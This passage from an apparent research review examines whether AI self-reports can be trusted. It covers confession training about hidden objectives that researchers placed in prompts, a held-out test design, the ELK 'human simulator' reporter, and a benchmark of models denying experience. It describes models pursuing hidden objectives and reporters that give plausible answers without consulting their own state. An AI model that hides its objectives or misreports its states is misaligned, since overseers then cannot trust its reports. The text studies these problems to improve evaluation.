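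This is some of the best evidence that accuracy carries over to reports that cannot be checked. Training that rewarded the model for saying what it held to be true carried over to new subjects, while training that rewarded it for being right by someone else's standard mostly did not. The result also suggests that labels need to be accurate, because transfer weakened when the researchers reversed 10% of the admissions at random, although Guo and colleagues' training on hints had still worked with 30% wrong labels.

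Part of the effect may have been disobedience. The model had to break an order to confess, and the training made it less likely in general to follow a system prompt over a conflicting user request (61% of the time, down from 72%). Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. A test in which honesty breaks no instruction would help show how much it contributed. The model also showed signs of rote learning. In several transcripts, when asked whether its objective had other details, it answered "Yes, my last reply was accurate," a sentence from its training data that doesn't fit the question.

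The transfer is impressive, but a hidden objective that researchers put in a prompt is still checkable, because they wrote it and know which runs contained it. On the scale above, the experiment belongs under new kinds of question. Its score also doesn't depend on what the model did. Models completed their hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and the correct report was the same whether or not they did. Li and colleagues warn that objectives acquired in training may behave differently, because a model might pursue one without being able to put it into words. In the photosynthesis quiz, nobody wrote "please the user" into the prompt, so even a model willing to report that objective would still have to find out whether it had it.

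### How to build a stand-in test

A developer can come closest to testing uncheckable reports by treating some checkable ones as if they were uncheckable. This test builds on Perez and Long's withheld categories, and the results above suggest how to make it stricter.

1. Collect several classes of question whose labels come from different methods, such as reruns, implanted habits and injected concepts.
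2. Before training, choose one class to withhold. It should resemble the questions that nobody can check. For "Did you want to please me?", a good choice would be preferences implanted as random weights, with questions in everyday words about what the model wants.
3. Remove that class from everything that shapes the model, including the examples given to graders and the tests used to choose between versions. Rewordings of the same questions have to go too.
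4. Train on the other classes. Train a control copy on similar questions that aren't about the model, and an outside model on the same records.
5. Score the withheld class once, and report the result whatever it is.

A developer who keeps adjusting the training until accuracy on the withheld class improves has in effect trained on that class. If the developer tries 20 versions of the training, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test on the withheld class by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

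The test must also include questions on which the plausible answer is false, because only those distinguish between the two reporters described by Christiano and colleagues. Suppose the plausible answer is true for 90 of 100 withheld questions. A model that always gives the plausible answer scores 90%, while a model that consults its own state and is right 85% of the time on both kinds of question scores only 85%. On the ten questions where the plausible answer is false, the first model gets none right and the second gets eight or nine. A developer should therefore report the score on those ten separately, alongside the score on the other 90, so that a model can't do well just by contradicting common sense.

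None of the studies in the table ran a test this strict. Binder and colleagues came close when they tested their trained GPT-4o on a broad set of questions about itself, and its overall score barely changed.

If a model trained to report on hints and injections can't report accurately on implanted preferences, that training gives no reason to trust its reports about preferences nobody implanted. Success would be weaker evidence, because developers can only score the withheld questions if they can check the answers, and a model might treat checkable questions differently from the rest.

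A developer could reduce this problem by recording a model's answers to questions that nobody can check yet, keeping the model and the answers unchanged, and scoring the answers if a way to check them appears. For example, this could have been done with reports of active concepts before concept injection was invented. Because the answers would predate the checking method, no grader could have rewarded the model for true ones. This approach would not cover questions that never become checkable.

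### Why consistent answers are not enough

A developer who lacks ground truth can test a model's reports for consistency by asking the same question in several ways. If a model answers no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?", Perez and Long would give its reports little weight. They add that the contradiction wouldn't prove that the model feels nothing. A parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well feel pain, but what it says isn't evidence either way.

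Agreement is much weaker evidence than contradiction. A model that always says no is perfectly consistent whether or not it is right. Compare it with a model that reads its own state and is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On a yes-or-no question asked twice, that model agrees with itself in

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of cases. A developer who chose the more consistent model would choose the one that consults nothing. The human simulator would pass as well, since people's beliefs about chatbots don't change when someone rewords the question.

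Comparing variants of a model has the same weakness. Two copies trained with different random seeds are still trained on the same human writing and the same raters' judgments, so they can share an error. Perez and Long's resilience test checks whether a model's answers stay the same when it is given counterarguments, just as a person with a stubbed toe would still believe they were in pain after reading an essay that denied it. But an answer that a developer has repeatedly trained a model to give may be just as resistant to counterarguments.

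Rewarding variation instead of consistency doesn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later document from the group behind the vault example, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so it should earn less reward. But it could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Similarly, a chatbot could sometimes report that it wanted to please and sometimes that it didn't, in a believable pattern unrelated to what it actually wanted.

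Agreement with an internal measurement is better evidence that a report is accurate, provided that someone has tested the measurement separately. For a concept such as dust, researchers can do this by injecting the concept into the model and checking whether the measurement detects it. For pain, they would also need a theory of consciousness to judge whether the model feels any. Perez and Long expect interpretability to be most useful at first for exposing bad reports, for instance by showing that an answer comes from science fiction in the training text.

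### Reports of experience

Questions about experience raise a further problem because developers often have a view about what the model should say. They can directly train a model to deny having feelings, by rewarding denials, or to claim them. Perez and Long note that a company may also reward claims of emotion unintentionally when it trains a romantic chatbot to appeal to users.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often released models deny having preferences or experience, using about 40 conversations with each of 115 models from more than 25 providers. In each conversation, the model was asked to say which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, and then to respond to that prompt. Finally, it described what its thinking was like during the task and rated it on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional". A language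 model labeled the first and last replies as denying, hedging or neither, and people checked a sample of the labels.

Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the first replies and denied experience in 18.0% of the last ones. The averages hide large differences.

| Model | Denied in first reply | Denied in last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
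| Qwen 3.5 family | 82–95% | 82–95% |

Of the 115 models, 84 stayed at or below 25% in both replies. That fits poorly with DeTure's opening claim that the major laboratories quietly agree that models should deny consciousness.

DeTure attributes the denials to training but did not train any models, so the study can't prove this. The explanation is still likely. The models learned from broadly similar human writing, so it would be a strange coincidence if inner experience varied by company. Differences in later training explain the pattern more simply, though differences in ability or in how models interpret the survey could also play a part. A researcher could test the cause directly by training one copy of a model to deny experience and another to claim it, keeping everything else the same. If both copies then answered consistently, their answers would show how each was trained, but not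 whether either has experience.

Some of DeTure's other conclusions need more caution. Models that denied preferences at the start denied experience later in 52% to 63% of conversations, compared with 10% to 16% for the others. This difference could arise because some models deny everything and others nothing, without the first reply affecting the last. The same applies to the finding that denial was less common after a model had chosen a prompt about consciousness. DeTure calls such prompts "protective" but grants that the direction of causation is unresolved.

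A deeper problem is that the benchmark has no ground truth. Each model's score is

score = 100 × (1 − denial rate),

with hedged replies counted as half a denial. A model that claimed a rich inner life in every conversation would score 100, whether or not it had one. DeTure argues that the denials are false because the models do choose prompts when given the chance. But the researchers asked for a prompt, and a program that picked one at random would also have supplied it. Whether choosing amounts to having a preference depends on what the word means. The survey's introduction also cites research on introspection in language models, which may encourage claims of experience. Perez and Long recommend leading questions in both directions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?"

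DeTure also finds that models prone to denial often choose themes such as libraries, erasure and in-between spaces, and reads these as consciousness in disguise. The paper admits that a human reader might see only imaginative fiction, and relies on another AI system's analysis for the deeper reading. (It names Claude as a co-author, although the benchmark ranks Claude models.)

DeTure claims that a model taught to misdescribe itself on this subject can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. This is the most important claim for anyone who trains self-reports. DeTure supports it with research in which the effects of narrow training on bad behavior spread to other subjects. That research makes the worry reasonable, but no one has tested whether training a model to deny experience has the same effect. A researcher could test this by comparing how accurately the two copies described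 above report on hints and implanted habits. If they did equally well, the problem would be limited to trained answers about experience. If the copy trained to deny experience did worse, and a copy trained to claim it did not, DeTure's case would be much stronger.

Perez and Long would avoid training a model toward either answer. They suggest discarding any training example in which the model makes a claim about its own experience, so that raters neither reward nor punish it. They would also filter claims about experience out of the text a model first learns from, or tag them so that the model can learn to answer without imitating them. Neither method is complete, because poems, novels and ordinary conversations are full of feelings. A model that had never read about pain also might not understand a question about it.

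Even training that rewards accuracy can change the states a model reports on. Suppose that a developer rewards a model for truthfulness and users reward it for saying that it enjoys their company. Perez and Long point out that the model can earn both rewards by coming to enjoy their company, if it is capable of that. Its report would then be true, but the training would have created the preference it describes.
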